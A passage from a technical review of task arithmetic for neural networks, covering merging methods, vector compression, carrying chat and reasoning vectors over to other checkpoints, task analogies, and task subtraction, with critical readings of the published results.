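Removing individual entries from task vectors, as TIES and DARE do, gives small and unreliable gains. When Zeng and colleagues merged 12 language tasks in RoBERTa-Base, an older text model, TIES scored 60.0% and the plain sum scored 62.6%. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) also notes that plain linear merging can beat DARE combined with TIES, depending on the model and settings.

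The two methods that treat a layer as a whole gain much more on the image tasks. In its designers' tests on the larger ViT-L/14, the layer-input method reached 92.6%, compared with 84.5% for task arithmetic and 93.5% for joint training on all eight datasets. Because it needs no labelled examples to choose λ, it also avoids the objection that those examples could be used for training instead. In the designers' tests with Llama, the merged model did much better at mathematics than the plain sum, but on one of the two coding tests it scored 84.7, below the plain sum's 87.7.

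### Do the refinements help with current language models?

The main large test is Hitit and colleagues' study of 48 public Llama 3 and Qwen3 checkpoints, in which the refinements did badly. The figures below are average changes in accuracy from the base model, in points, over 16 general benchmarks. Model Stock moves the base model part of the way towards the average of the checkpoints, by a distance that depends on the angles between their task vectors. Iso-C adds the task vectors and then makes all the singular values of the sum equal.

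| Method | 2 merged | 6 merged | 12 merged | Share of 6-way merges that beat the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 | 100% |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 | 87% |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 | 82% |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 | 8% |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 | 12% |

A sixth method, Subspace Boosting, strengthens the weak pieces of a merged vector. Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting lost 4.52 points with two checkpoints and gained 1.07 with twelve, about the same as without it.

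The best method in this table averages the vectors, which changes the model less than a plain sum does. The study's formula doesn't match its discussion because the software, MergeKit, divided the sum by the number of vectors, as an appendix explains. For twelve vectors, that equals a plain sum with λ = 0.083. When Hitit and colleagues turned the division off, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose, even within the usual range.

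They attribute the result to cancellation. These checkpoints weren't specialists in separate tasks, so many of their differences were closer to noise, which averaging shrinks towards zero. TIES prevents this shrinkage. In the three-weight example, it sets the first weight to 0.5, while the plain sum leaves it at 0.1. TIES did best when it kept either very few entries or almost all of them, and keeping almost all of them makes it practically the same as task arithmetic.

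The heavy losses of TSV-Merge and Iso-C are harder to interpret. Both moved the weights much further from the base model than the other methods did, often a distance of 100 to 300, while the others stayed below 50. Hitit and colleagues report trying a range of λ for task arithmetic and for TIES, which they then ran at λ = 0.1. They report no such search for TSV-Merge or Iso-C, which they ran at λ = 1. A smaller λ would have kept both closer to the base model and probably removed much of the loss, though it might not have produced a gain.

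Song and Zheng's 2026 survey is more favourable to the refinements, and they count TIES and DARE among the advances that made it possible to combine specialised models in a principled way. The two views partly concern different tasks. The layer-wise methods are much better at keeping eight separate image skills in one model, while a plain average is safer for improving general ability by combining assorted checkpoints. Hitit and colleagues tested neither DARE nor the layer-input method, so it is still unclear how well those two work on assorted checkpoints.

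### Compressing many vectors into a few

Each task vector is as large as the model, so a big collection takes a lot of memory to store and load. According to Zeng and colleagues, learning coefficients for 72 fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/32 requires more than 200 gigabytes of memory. They replace T task vectors with a smaller number M of basis vectors. Each basis vector is a weighted average of the original vectors, with weights that are positive and add up to 1. They rebuild each original vector from the basis using a small table of M × T numbers, and train the weights and the table together to minimize the rebuilding error.

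Principal component analysis, the standard way to compress a set of vectors, minimizes error but is poorly suited to addition. The sign of each of its directions is arbitrary, so adding a positive multiple of one may move the model away from a task, whereas an average of task vectors always points toward some of the tasks.

On ViT-B/32, compression to half as many basis vectors as tasks lowered plain addition's accuracy from 70.8% to 68.9% for eight tasks and raised it by 0.8 points for 20 tasks. On ViT-L/14 with eight tasks, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 73.6%. The base model scores 69.8%, so compression removed three quarters of the gain from adding the vectors. Zeng and colleagues also report keeping up to 97% of full performance with a quarter of the vectors, using a different merging method that learns which weights matter for each task. In the same test on 12 language tasks, plain addition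 fell from 62.6% to 47.2%.

According to their theory, compression does not harm addition, because the bound on the loss is the same with and without it. But that bound guarantees nothing better than the unmodified base model, so it is of little use for judging accuracy. Nearly right angles between the vectors make compression lose more information. For example, if eight vectors of equal length are all at right angles to one another, any four directions can capture at most half of their total squared length.

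Subtracting a task requires that task's own vector, which has to be rebuilt from the basis with some error. On ViT-L/14, subtracting the original vectors lowered average accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten to 19.0%, while subtracting vectors rebuilt from half as many basis vectors lowered it to 27.0%. Principal components did better, lowering it to 17.8%, because their arbitrary signs cancel out in the rebuilding.

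## Adding a fine-tuning difference to a different checkpoint

A task vector doesn't have to go back into the base model it came from. People also take the difference θ_ft − θ_pre and add it to some other checkpoint, θ′:

θ_new = θ′ + λ(θ_ft − θ_pre)

Often θ′ is a newer version of the base model, and the user adds τ to avoid repeating the fine-tuning. θ′ may also be the base model after further training on another language or a specialist field, which adds knowledge but not the ability to hold a conversation. Or it may be a fine-tuned model that has lost some of its safety training, which τ restores. These edits usually use λ = 1.

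When θ′ comes from further training of θ_pre, it equals θ_pre + τ_text, where τ_text is the change from that training. Adding λτ gives θ_pre + τ_text + λτ, which is ordinary addition of two task vectors to the base model, although τ_text can be much larger than the change from a short fine-tune.

With a new version of the base model, the assumption is that fine-tuning θ′ on the same data would change its weights in about the same way. A single step of gradient descent shows where this can fail. Starting from θ′, the step would give

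τ′ = −η∇ℒ(θ′) ≈ τ − ηH(θ′ − θ_pre)

where H describes how the gradient varies with the weights. Using τ in place of τ′ ignores the last term, which grows with the distance between the two checkpoints. It also depends on the direction of the move, because H is large in some directions and close to zero in others.

### What must match

*Reasoning Vectors* (Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem, 2025) lists three conditions for this kind of addition. The architectures must be identical, as in all task arithmetic, and the tokenizers must match. A tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces, and a language model has a row of weights for each number. If number 500 stands for different pieces in the two models, the addition changes the wrong row. The checkpoints should also come from the same pre-training family. This is looser than the requirement of a shared starting point, since θ′ only has to be close to θ_pre.

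A fine-tuning difference can be added to a model with a different vocabulary by leaving out the layers that depend on the vocabulary. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) added a vector from Mistral 7B, without those two layers, to Breeze, a Traditional Chinese model built on Mistral with a vocabulary of a different size. With λ = 0.5, the result scored 7.77 out of 10 on the paper's test of answer quality, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own instruction-tuned version.

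### Chat vectors

A chat vector is the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model. Huang and colleagues mostly used Llama 2, whose chat version Meta had trained on example answers and then on human preferences. They trained the 13-billion-weight base model further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and added the chat vector. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same Chinese model on about 80,000 prompts and answers that GPT-4 had written. They also tested Chinese-LLaMA, which another group had trained and fine-tuned.

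The test had 80 questions in Chinese. GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 10, with its own answers counting as 10.

| Model | Traditional Chinese Llama | Chinese-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 6.13 | 7.58 |
| Chat vector, no fine-tuning | 7.03 | 7.07 |
| Fine-tuned, then chat vector | 7.37 | 7.86 |
| Half the chat vector, no fine-tuning | not tested | 4.61 |
| Fine-tuned, then half the chat vector | not tested | 7.89 |

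Adding the chat vector alone worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on one model and worse on the other, and using both worked better than either alone. The only grader was another language model. The vector contains the results of Meta's much more expensive training, including human feedback that the fine-tuned models never had. The comparison therefore shows that this training can be reused in Chinese, but not that addition beats fine-tuning on equal data.

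The order of the steps also matters. Training Llama 2's chat model on Chinese text and then fine-tuning it gave a score of 6.46, while adding the chat vector last gave 7.37. Further training seems to erase some of the chat ability. In a separate test on the English version of the questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 1.64 after Chinese training and fine-tuning, but 7.04 after Chinese training plus the chat vector.

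The main failure was that the edited models often answered in English. Chinese-LLaMA with the chat vector answered in Chinese on only 65% of the 80 questions and 20.9% of a separate set of safety prompts. Halving the vector fixed the language almost completely, but in the model without fine-tuning it also cut the quality score to 4.61 and raised the share of unsafe answers to insulting prompts from 2.5% to 47.5%. Halving the vector did little harm only in the fine-tuned model.

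With fine-tuning alone, the Traditional Chinese model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of insulting prompts and 37.5% of prompts about crime. With the chat vector alone, those rates were 13.5% and 8.0%, though the rate for prompts about physical harm was 5.5%, up from 1.5%. Only 62.6% of the chat-vector model's answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese, so some of the improvement may come from English refusals to Chinese questions.

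The method isn't limited to Chinese. A Korean Llama 2 scored 6.08 with the chat vector and 4.15 with fine-tuning.

### Moving a fine-tune to a new model version

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether an old fine-tune can be carried over to a new base model. They subtracted the Llama 3.0 base model from Llama 3.0 Instruct, both with 8 billion weights, and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. The ordinary fine-tune is Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct. All figures are percentages.

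| Benchmark | 3.1 base | 3.1 base + 3.0 vector | 3.0 Instruct | 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 50.3 |
| School science (ARC-C) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 82.4 | 83.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 72.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

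The edited model beats Llama 3.1 Instruct on two benchmarks but is 20 points behind it on competition mathematics. Anyone who can make this edit already has Llama 3.0 Instruct, and the edited model scores within 1.3 points of it on every test except instruction following. The upgrade therefore made little difference on the other tests, although Lin and colleagues stress the edited model's large gains over the 3.1 base model.

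One reason is that the two base models score within two points of each other on all six benchmarks, so the newer fine-tuning improved results more than the new base did. Adding the 3.1 vector to the 3.0 base gave 44.7% on competition mathematics, compared with 28.8% for Llama 3.0 Instruct, although the graduate science score fell from 31.5% to 25.9%.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on roughly 15,000 examples in each of three languages and added the differences to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multilingual knowledge test, this raised Llama 3.1 Instruct's accuracy from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy and from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish. In Sinhala, it lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the fine-tuned older model. The updated Llama 3.1 scored 1.5 points higher than the fine-tuned older model in Malagasy and no higher in Turkish, where both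 reached 43.2%.

### Reasoning vectors

Zbeeb and colleagues tried to isolate what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning. They took two public versions of Qwen2.5 trained on the same school mathematics problems from GSM8K. One had learned from worked solutions by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other had learned by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reasoning vector is

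v = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT

Both models have learned the GSM8K material, so the subtraction should remove that knowledge and leave the effect of reinforcement learning. Whether it does depends on how the GRPO model was made, and the paper describes it both as trained further from the SFT model and as trained separately from the same base. If it was trained from the SFT model, v is the task vector of the last training stage, but if it was trained separately, adding v also subtracts the supervised fine-tune.

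They added v to Qwen2.5-Instruct at two sizes, with λ = 1.

| Model and benchmark | Instruct | + vector | + vector and "Think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
| 1.5B, coding (HumanEval) | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| 1.5B, logic puzzles (BigBenchHard) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| 7B, science questions (SciQ) | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| 7B, logic puzzles (BigBenchHard) | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

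The last column overstates the vector's effect because the unedited models did not receive the "Think step by step" prompt. In a single run with the small model, the vector alone raised the GSM8K score by 2.6 points. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, based on the benchmark's 1,319 test problems.

The ten-point gain on logic puzzles is less impressive than it looks. Three of the five puzzle types are multiple choice, and guessing on those alone would average about 11% over the whole set. The unedited small model scored below that, so it may often have failed to give an answer in the expected form. The GSM8K baseline is also low. The unedited 7B Qwen model scored 55.3%, while Llama 3.0 8B Instruct reached 81.1% in tests by Lin and colleagues, which put eight worked examples in the prompt. A better prompt might produce some of the same gains as the vector.

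The paper does not compare the edited model with an Instruct model trained directly with reinforcement learning. The closest comparison is with the GRPO model that the vector came from. On GSM8K, at the small size and with the step-by-step prompt, that model scored 46.8% and the edited model scored 50.0%.

Zbeeb and colleagues also subtracted the vector from the small Instruct model, and its GSM8K score fell to 33.4% even with the step-by-step prompt. They take this as strong evidence that the vector carries reasoning ability. A random change of the same size might also have hurt the model, so without that control the drop is weak evidence about reasoning.

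### How the result worsens with distance

The best evidence on distance comes from OLMo 2 7B, an open language model whose developers released checkpoints from partway through pre-training. Lin and colleagues took three checkpoints from the first stage, which used general web text, and two from the second, which used higher-quality text with more science and mathematics. They fine-tuned all five on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each resulting vector to each of the other four checkpoints. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for two of the recipients.

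| Source of the vector | Added to end of stage 1 | Added to end of stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 24.4 | 65.5 |
| Stage 1, 300,000 steps | 32.0 | 19.6 |
| Stage 1, 600,000 steps | 39.8 | 17.3 |
| Stage 1, end (929,000 steps) | 60.4 (own fine-tune) | 70.3 |
| Stage 2, 6,000 steps | 22.6 | 77.1 |
| Stage 2, end (12,000 steps) | 24.0 | 75.5 (own fine-tune) |

A vector from a nearby checkpoint can match ordinary fine-tuning, as in the last column (77.1%). Vectors from early checkpoints cut the final checkpoint's accuracy from 65.5% to below 20%.

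The number of training steps between two checkpoints poorly predicts how well a vector will transfer. Moving a vector from 600,000 steps to the end of the first stage, more than 300,000 steps later, raised accuracy by 15 points, but moving one back from only 6,000 steps into the second stage lowered it by two points. The change in training data seems to matter more than the amount of training. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between checkpoints in one linearly connected region of weight space, and the scores are consistent with this.

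They also conclude that stronger base models make better use of a transferred vector. That is harder to accept, because the two strong checkpoints in this experiment are also the closest pair, only 6,000 steps apart, and their closeness alone could explain their success.

The distance between checkpoints affects some skills more than others. Adding the full difference between OLMo 2 Instruct and its base to the checkpoint from the end of the first stage of pre-training raised its instruction-following score from 15.7% to 68.3%, close to the Instruct model's 75.6%. On GSM8K, the edited model reached only 40.2%, compared with 85.3% for the Instruct model. A vector may change how a model responds without supplying the mathematics that the model learns in later pre-training.

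### A better start for more training

If further training is possible, the transferred model is usually a better starting point than the plain base model. Lin and colleagues combined OLMo checkpoints with vectors from other checkpoints and fine-tuned all 20 combinations on the same mathematics data. All 20 scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, and 17 did on a set of competition problems. They also reached a given accuracy in fewer training steps.

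Even the damaged models recovered with training. The final checkpoint with the earliest vector added rose from 19.6% before training to 78.6% after, compared with 75.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 77.2% when the vector came from the closest checkpoint. The score before training therefore doesn't show which vector to choose.

Part of the advantage may come from extra training. Each run covered the 220,000 examples just over once, so a model that starts with a transferred vector has in effect had two passes over the data, compared with one for ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who already has the vector doesn't need to repeat the first pass, but a fair test of transfer itself would give the base model two passes as well. The gains didn't clearly extend to other tests. When the closest vector was added before fine-tuning, the final checkpoint did slightly better than with ordinary fine-tuning on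 graduate science questions (28.2% against 26.2%) and slightly worse on problems about tables (46.4% against 48.5%).

### Separately pre-trained models

Two methods from 2026 relax the shared-checkpoint requirement further, though both need data from the task. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, rotate each layer's task vector to fit the new model, using a few examples to match the two models' layer inputs and their gradients at the layer outputs. Between two CLIP-type models of the same design but with different pre-training data, plain addition lowered average accuracy on eight image tasks from 62.2% to 54.2%. Rotation with five examples per class raised it to 80.0%, compared with 92.9% for direct fine-tuning. The method also works between models of different width and depth if their layers can be paired up. Park and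 Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, compare similarities between images and the task's class names instead of weights. They record how fine-tuning changes these similarities, then solve for an edit to the new model's last layer that produces the same changes. Across six families of image-text models, combining two tasks from two other models raised accuracy on them by 18.1 and 11.6 points. These gains were 80% and 74% of those from records made on the receiving model. The method needs unlabelled images and class names, and it gave almost no improvement in recognising scenes or makes and models of car.

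## Task analogies: reaching a task without labelled data

A task analogy estimates the task vector of one fine-tuned model from the vectors of three others. People use it when the task they want has no labelled data (examples paired with the right answers). The method in the previous section adds the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base to another checkpoint. An analogy instead adds the difference between two fine-tuned models.

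### Deriving the formula

Suppose four tasks satisfy "A is to B as C is to D". In terms of weights, this means that turning a model for A into a model for B takes the same change as turning a model for C into a model for D:

θ_B − θ_A ≈ θ_D − θ_C

Subtracting θ_pre from all four models leaves both differences as they were, so τ_B − τ_A ≈ τ_D − τ_C. Moving τ_C to the other side gives the formula:

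τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

The four vectors end at the corners of a parallelogram, so the arrow from A to B has the same length and direction as the arrow from C to D. For example, in a model with two weights, if τ_A = (0.1, 0.2), τ_B = (0.4, 0.1) and τ_C = (0.2, 0.6), the arrow from A to B is (0.3, −0.1). Adding it to τ_C gives an estimate of (0.5, 0.5) for τ_D.

The tasks in an analogy usually differ in two respects, such as where the text comes from (Amazon or Yelp) and what the model learns to do with it (predict more text or judge sentiment). The method assumes that the effects of these two differences add up, so that switching from Amazon to Yelp changes the weights in the same way whatever the model is learning to do. The estimate therefore leaves out anything specific to one combination. For example, if "cold" is a complaint about a meal but not about a drinks cooler, a model has to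 learn that from Yelp sentiment labels, because it can't learn it directly from the other three tasks.

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a one-layer network, a suitable weighted sum of task vectors can succeed on a new task if at least one of the known tasks is related to it.

### Yelp reviews without Yelp labels

Ilharco and colleagues tested the formula on review sentiment. A was language modelling on unlabelled Amazon text, B was language modelling on unlabelled Yelp text, C was Amazon sentiment, and D, the target, was Yelp sentiment. For the language modelling, they cut the text into consecutive chunks of 128 tokens and trained the model to produce each chunk from the one before it. They then repeated the test with the two sites swapped.

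The baseline is a model fine-tuned on the other site's labels, and the upper limit is a model fine-tuned on the target's own labels. The last row gives the share of the gap between them that the analogy closed.

| Accuracy (%) | Yelp, T5-small | Yelp, T5-base | Yelp, T5-large | Amazon, T5-small | Amazon, T5-base | Amazon, T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other site's labels | 88.6 | 92.3 | 95.0 | 87.9 | 90.8 | 94.8 |
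| Analogy | 89.9 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 89.0 | 92.7 | 95.2 |
| Target's own labels | 91.1 | 93.4 | 95.5 | 90.2 | 93.2 | 95.5 |
| Gap closed | 52% | 64% | 20% | 48% | 79% | 57% |

The analogy helped in all six cases and closed about half the gap on average. But the gaps are small, because a model trained on Amazon reviews is already good at Yelp reviews, and the average gain is only 0.9 points. The percentages are also unstable. For T5-large on Yelp, the 20% comes from a gain of 0.1 points, the smallest difference the table can show.

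These results use two scaling coefficients instead of one:

τ_new = λ_1·τ_C + λ_2·(τ_B − τ_A)

The sentiment vector τ_C gives the model the ability to do the task, while the difference between the language-modelling vectors only adapts that ability to other text. A single coefficient of 0.5 would halve both. Ilharco and colleagues tried all 121 combinations of 11 values for each coefficient and found that a higher weight on the sentiment vector worked better at every model size. The best weight on the language-modelling vectors was lower for the smallest model and higher for the largest.

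The search for coefficients weakens the result in two ways. It could select the baseline model, by setting λ_1 = 1 and λ_2 = 0. And if the held-out examples used to choose the coefficients were labelled Yelp reviews, the method needed some target labels, although not for training.

### Sketches and photographs

Ilharco and colleagues next tested combinations that are rare in the available data. They took 125 kinds of object that appear both in ImageNet's photographs and in a collection of human sketches, and split these kinds into two halves. This gave four groups, which they illustrate as real dogs, real lions, sketched dogs and sketched lions. To recognise sketched lions, they started with the vector for sketched dogs, added the vector for real lions and subtracted the vector for real dogs. They repeated the test with each group as the target, for three sizes of CLIP.

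On average, accuracy on the target group was 3.4 points higher than with the unmodified CLIP model. Nearly all of this gain came from sketches, which improved by an average of 6.3 points, compared with 0.5 points for photographs. CLIP already recognised between 86% and 96% of the photographs, so there was less room for improvement.

Ilharco and colleagues estimate that the analogy works about as well as fine-tuning on a hundred labelled images from the target group. Its average accuracy was 86.6%, between the 85.9% from fine-tuning on one image of each kind of object (about 62 images) and the 87.0% from fine-tuning on two (about 124). When some labelled images were available, starting from the edited model still helped, but with four images of each kind the advantage shrank to 0.2–1.1 percentage points.

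The unmodified model is a weak baseline here because it has had no fine-tuning on sketches. The vector for sketched dogs might improve the recognition of sketched lions without any subtraction. A further experiment provides some evidence that the subtraction matters. When each of the three vectors had its own coefficient, the best values averaged 0.32 for the two added vectors and 0.28 for the subtracted one. If subtracting the vector for real dogs were useless, its best coefficient should have been near zero. Using separate coefficients improved accuracy by another 0.7 points but required about a thousand evaluations instead of ten.

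### Kings and queens

Ilharco and colleagues tried an image version of the best-known analogy in language research, that king is to queen as man is to woman. They collected 50 pictures each of kings, queens, men and women through Google Images. For each category, they fine-tuned CLIP separately on the other three, for 40 steps each, and combined the resulting task vectors. For example, the vector for kings is the queens vector plus the men vector minus the women vector.

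CLIP's pre-training data included many images of kings, so a fair test could not use the category's real name. The researchers called the new category "something" in every fine-tune and had the model choose between it and the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Before editing, CLIP almost never chose "something", and its accuracy was 0%. After editing, the smallest model put 30% of the kings and 42% of the queens in the new category, and the largest put 100% of both in it. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most one percentage point.

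These figures are less impressive than they look. All three fine-tunes teach the model to label pictures of people as "something", and the edited model only has to do the same for one more kind of person. It doesn't have to tell a king from a queen, since only pictures of the target category and of ImageNet's objects count towards the scores. The queen vector alone might do nearly as well on kings, but the experiment doesn't test this.

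### Later applications

Later work has used the formula when data for the desired combination is expensive to collect. The table shows what each letter stands for in that work.

| Application | A | B | C | D, the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Synthetic speech, other topics | Real speech, other topics | Synthetic speech, target topic | Real speech, target topic |
| Handwriting recognition | Synthetic writing, other language | Real writing, other language | Synthetic writing, target language | Real writing, target language |
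| Document ranking | General text (the base model) | Text in the target field or language | Ranking results of general web searches | Ranking in the target field or language |
| Later years | Unlabelled text, old year | Unlabelled text, new year | Labelled task, old year | Labelled task, new year |

### From synthetic to real speech

A text-to-speech program can read out any text, so it can produce unlimited training data for a speech recogniser. But synthetic speech lacks the accents and background noise of real recordings, so a recogniser trained on it makes more mistakes on real speech. Su, Farn and colleagues (2024), in *Task Arithmetic can Mitigate Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried to correct this with a task analogy. They used a collection of 16,521 spoken commands to a virtual assistant, sorted into 18 topics such as music and email. They took each topic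 in turn as the target, using only its text, and used real recordings for the other 17.

Their baseline was a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which they had fine-tuned on real and synthetic speech from the 17 topics and then on synthetic speech for the target. It got 21.2% of words wrong on average, and the analogy lowered this to 19.0%. Sixteen topics improved, but four of them (general commands, social media, dates and times, and music) accounted for about four fifths of the net reduction, and several others barely changed. The error rate on weather commands rose from 15.5% to 20.4%.

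How much the analogy helps depends on the text-to-speech program. For four of the topics, Su and colleagues compared BARK, the program in their main experiment, with two others. With BARK, the analogy lowered the average error rate on these topics from 20.7% to 18.4%. With another program, XTTS, it lowered the rate from 17.4% to 16.9%. Switching from BARK to XTTS therefore reduced errors more than the analogy did, and left less error for the analogy to correct.

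The failure on weather seems to come from that particular vector, not the topic. Su and colleagues computed a separate difference for each of the 17 other topics and averaged the differences. With this averaged vector, the error rate on weather was 15.1%, slightly below the baseline, and the average error rate across the four topics fell to 16.9%. Averaging presumably cancels some of the effects specific to one training run or topic.

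### From synthetic to real handwriting

In *Zero-Shot Synthetic-to-Real Handwritten Text Recognition via Task Analogies*, Garrido-Munoz, Panariello and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea across languages. They rendered 25 million images of text in each of five languages (English, French, Italian, Spanish and German) with about 3,700 handwriting fonts. No suitable pre-trained model existed, so they trained a common base model on plain versions of these images. They then fine-tuned a copy of the base model for each language on versions with realistic backgrounds and distortions, which gave a synthetic model for that language, and trained each synthetic model further on real pages. The change in weights from this last stage is the correction from synthetic to real. They added the corrections from other languages to the target language's synthetic model.

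The experiment used six recogniser designs of up to 523 million weights. Models trained only on synthetic writing had a character error rate of 38.2% on real pages, averaged over the six designs. The best method tested adds the corrections from all the other languages, weighting each by how many short character sequences the language shares with the target, and it lowered the average to 32.6%. Training on real pages in the target language gives an average of 4.8%, so the analogy closed about a sixth of the gap, much less than in the sentiment test.

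This experiment limits the use of target labels more strictly than the sentiment test. Garrido-Munoz and colleagues chose the scaling coefficient using only real pages from other languages. Choosing it on the target language would have lowered the error rate by only 0.4 to 1.5 points, which suggests the coefficient carries over well to the target language.

They also conclude that weighting by linguistic similarity consistently beats treating all languages alike, but the difference is small. A plain average of the corrections gave 33.0%, and for one of the six designs it was slightly better than the weighted version. Adding the corrections without averaging or weighting them was much riskier. With the smallest TrOCR model, the average error rate went from 39.7% to 54.8%, mostly because the rate for German rose from 81% to 168%. (It can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors.)

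The analogy worked best for Italian, where one design's character error rate fell from 45.4% to 28.4%. It hardly worked for German, where the average fell only from 80.6% to 79.3%. The German pages date from the 15th to the 19th century, and their script may have little in common with modern handwriting fonts. A recogniser that gets four characters in five wrong is a poor starting point, and a correction borrowed from other languages can't supply the letter shapes it never learned. The pages also differ in age as well as language. The English ones are from 1999 and the Spanish ones from 1545, so the change from synthetic to real handwriting is unlikely to be the same for both, although the formula requires it to be.

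The comparison with synthetic training alone omits an obvious baseline, a single recogniser trained on the real pages of all the other languages and used directly on the target. Without that result, it isn't clear how much the arithmetic adds beyond training on real handwriting.

### Ranking documents in a new field or language

In *Investigating Task Arithmetic for Zero-Shot Information Retrieval*, Braga, Kasela and colleagues (2025) ranked search results in fields without labelled searches. They used only public models. One had learned to rank results from MS MARCO, a large set of English web searches, and another had been trained further on biomedical or scientific text. A is the base model, so τ_A is zero and the formula reduces to adding two task vectors. The resulting models reordered the top 100 documents from a keyword search, combining their scores with the keyword scores.

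Without any target labels, Braga and colleagues set the coefficient on the field's vector to 1. Across five models and four biomedical and scientific collections, the resulting rankers beat the plain MS MARCO ranker in only 4 of 20 cases. The researchers then used a small amount of labelled data from two of the four collections to choose a coefficient for each model, which came out between 0.3 and 0.9. This gave an average gain of 0.7 points out of 100 on NDCG@10, a measure that rewards putting relevant documents near the top of the first ten. The largest gain, from 71.2 to 75.3, was for T5-Base on articles about COVID-19. With the largest model, Llama 2 7B, scores hardly changed on two collections and fell slightly on the other two.

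Results were better when Braga and colleagues added vectors for four languages to a multilingual ranker, all with a coefficient of 1 and no tuning.

| NDCG@10 | German | Spanish | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO ranker | 51.3 | 37.9 | 23.4 | 39.8 |
| With the language's vector | 53.7 | 40.5 | 27.8 | 43.5 |

The gain for English is larger than the gains for German and Spanish, even though the ranker had already trained on English searches. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from something other than knowledge of the language, such as the extra training on text. Adding the French vector to the ranker and testing it on German would help separate the two explanations.

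### Updating a model to a later year

Labelled datasets go out of date, but new unlabelled text is always available. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) made "time vectors", which are the task vectors of T5 models fine-tuned on text from a single year or month.

The vectors of neighbouring years are more alike than those of distant ones, and a model fine-tuned on one year does steadily worse on text from years further away. Models for single months also do relatively well on the same month in other years. For a task of classifying political affiliation, Nylund and colleagues averaged the vectors for the first and last years, 2015 and 2020, which requires labels for both, and tested the resulting model on the years between. It scored 0.78 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for the two separate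 models and 0.83 for models fine-tuned on the year being tested.

The analogy needs labels only from the old year. Nylund and colleagues used unlabelled news and tweets to update a news summariser from 2012 to each year up to 2016, and the political classifier from 2015 to each year up to 2020. The improvement over the old model grew as the years got further apart and was greater for the larger models, T5-large and T5-3B. On political affiliation, however, the analogy didn't help T5-small and made T5-large worse on 2016 and 2017.

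Even these failures are the best results the paper found for each target year after trying 324 combinations of coefficients, with a separate coefficient for each of the three vectors. A user without labels from the new year couldn't tell which combination to pick.

Nylund and colleagues were also surprised to find that changing only the coefficient of the old task vector could improve results on later years. That edit contains no information about the later years. It may just correct a fine-tune that moved the weights too little or too far, and an analogy with a free coefficient on τ_C gets the same benefit. The right baseline for such an analogy is therefore the old task vector at its own best coefficient, which is also missing from the reported results of the sentiment test with T5.

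## Subtracting a task vector: the procedure and the first measurements

In an analogy, subtracting one task vector corrects another. Subtraction can also be used alone to remove something from a model. Researchers use the word "subtraction" for three different operations, and success at one is weak evidence about the other two.

### Three operations called subtraction

The simplest use of subtraction is undoing a known fine-tune. If a model's weights are θ_pre + τ, subtracting τ with λ = 1 restores θ_pre, apart from rounding. Anyone who still has the base model could load it instead, so the operation is mainly useful for taking one vector out of a sum. Subtracting λτ_2 from the merged model θ_pre + λ(τ_1 + τ_2 + τ_3) leaves exactly the merge of the other two tasks. If someone trained the model further after adding τ, the result is no longer exact, because subtraction leaves in place later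 changes that would have been different without τ.

A second operation subtracts the scaled task vector from the base model's weights, giving θ_pre − λτ. It is meant to remove something the model learned in pre-training, such as reading digits. Nobody has a separate vector for what pre-training contributed to that ability, so the editor fine-tunes the model to be even better at the task, then moves the base weights in the opposite direction. Only experiments can show how the edited model behaves.

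The remaining operation removes one part of what a model learned jointly. Suppose a developer trained a classifier on 100 categories together and now has to remove five of them. The result should match a retrained model, one trained again without the five. The total change τ_m is known, but not how much of it came from the unwanted data. The earlier expansion for two training steps shows why the total doesn't split cleanly. If the first step uses the unwanted data and the second uses the rest, with gradients g_F and g_R at the starting point, then

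τ_m ≈ −η(g_F + g_R) + η²H_R g_F

where H_R describes how the gradient on the remaining data varies with the weights. The last term depends on both datasets and belongs to neither alone, so the editor has to estimate the part to subtract.

### The 95% rule

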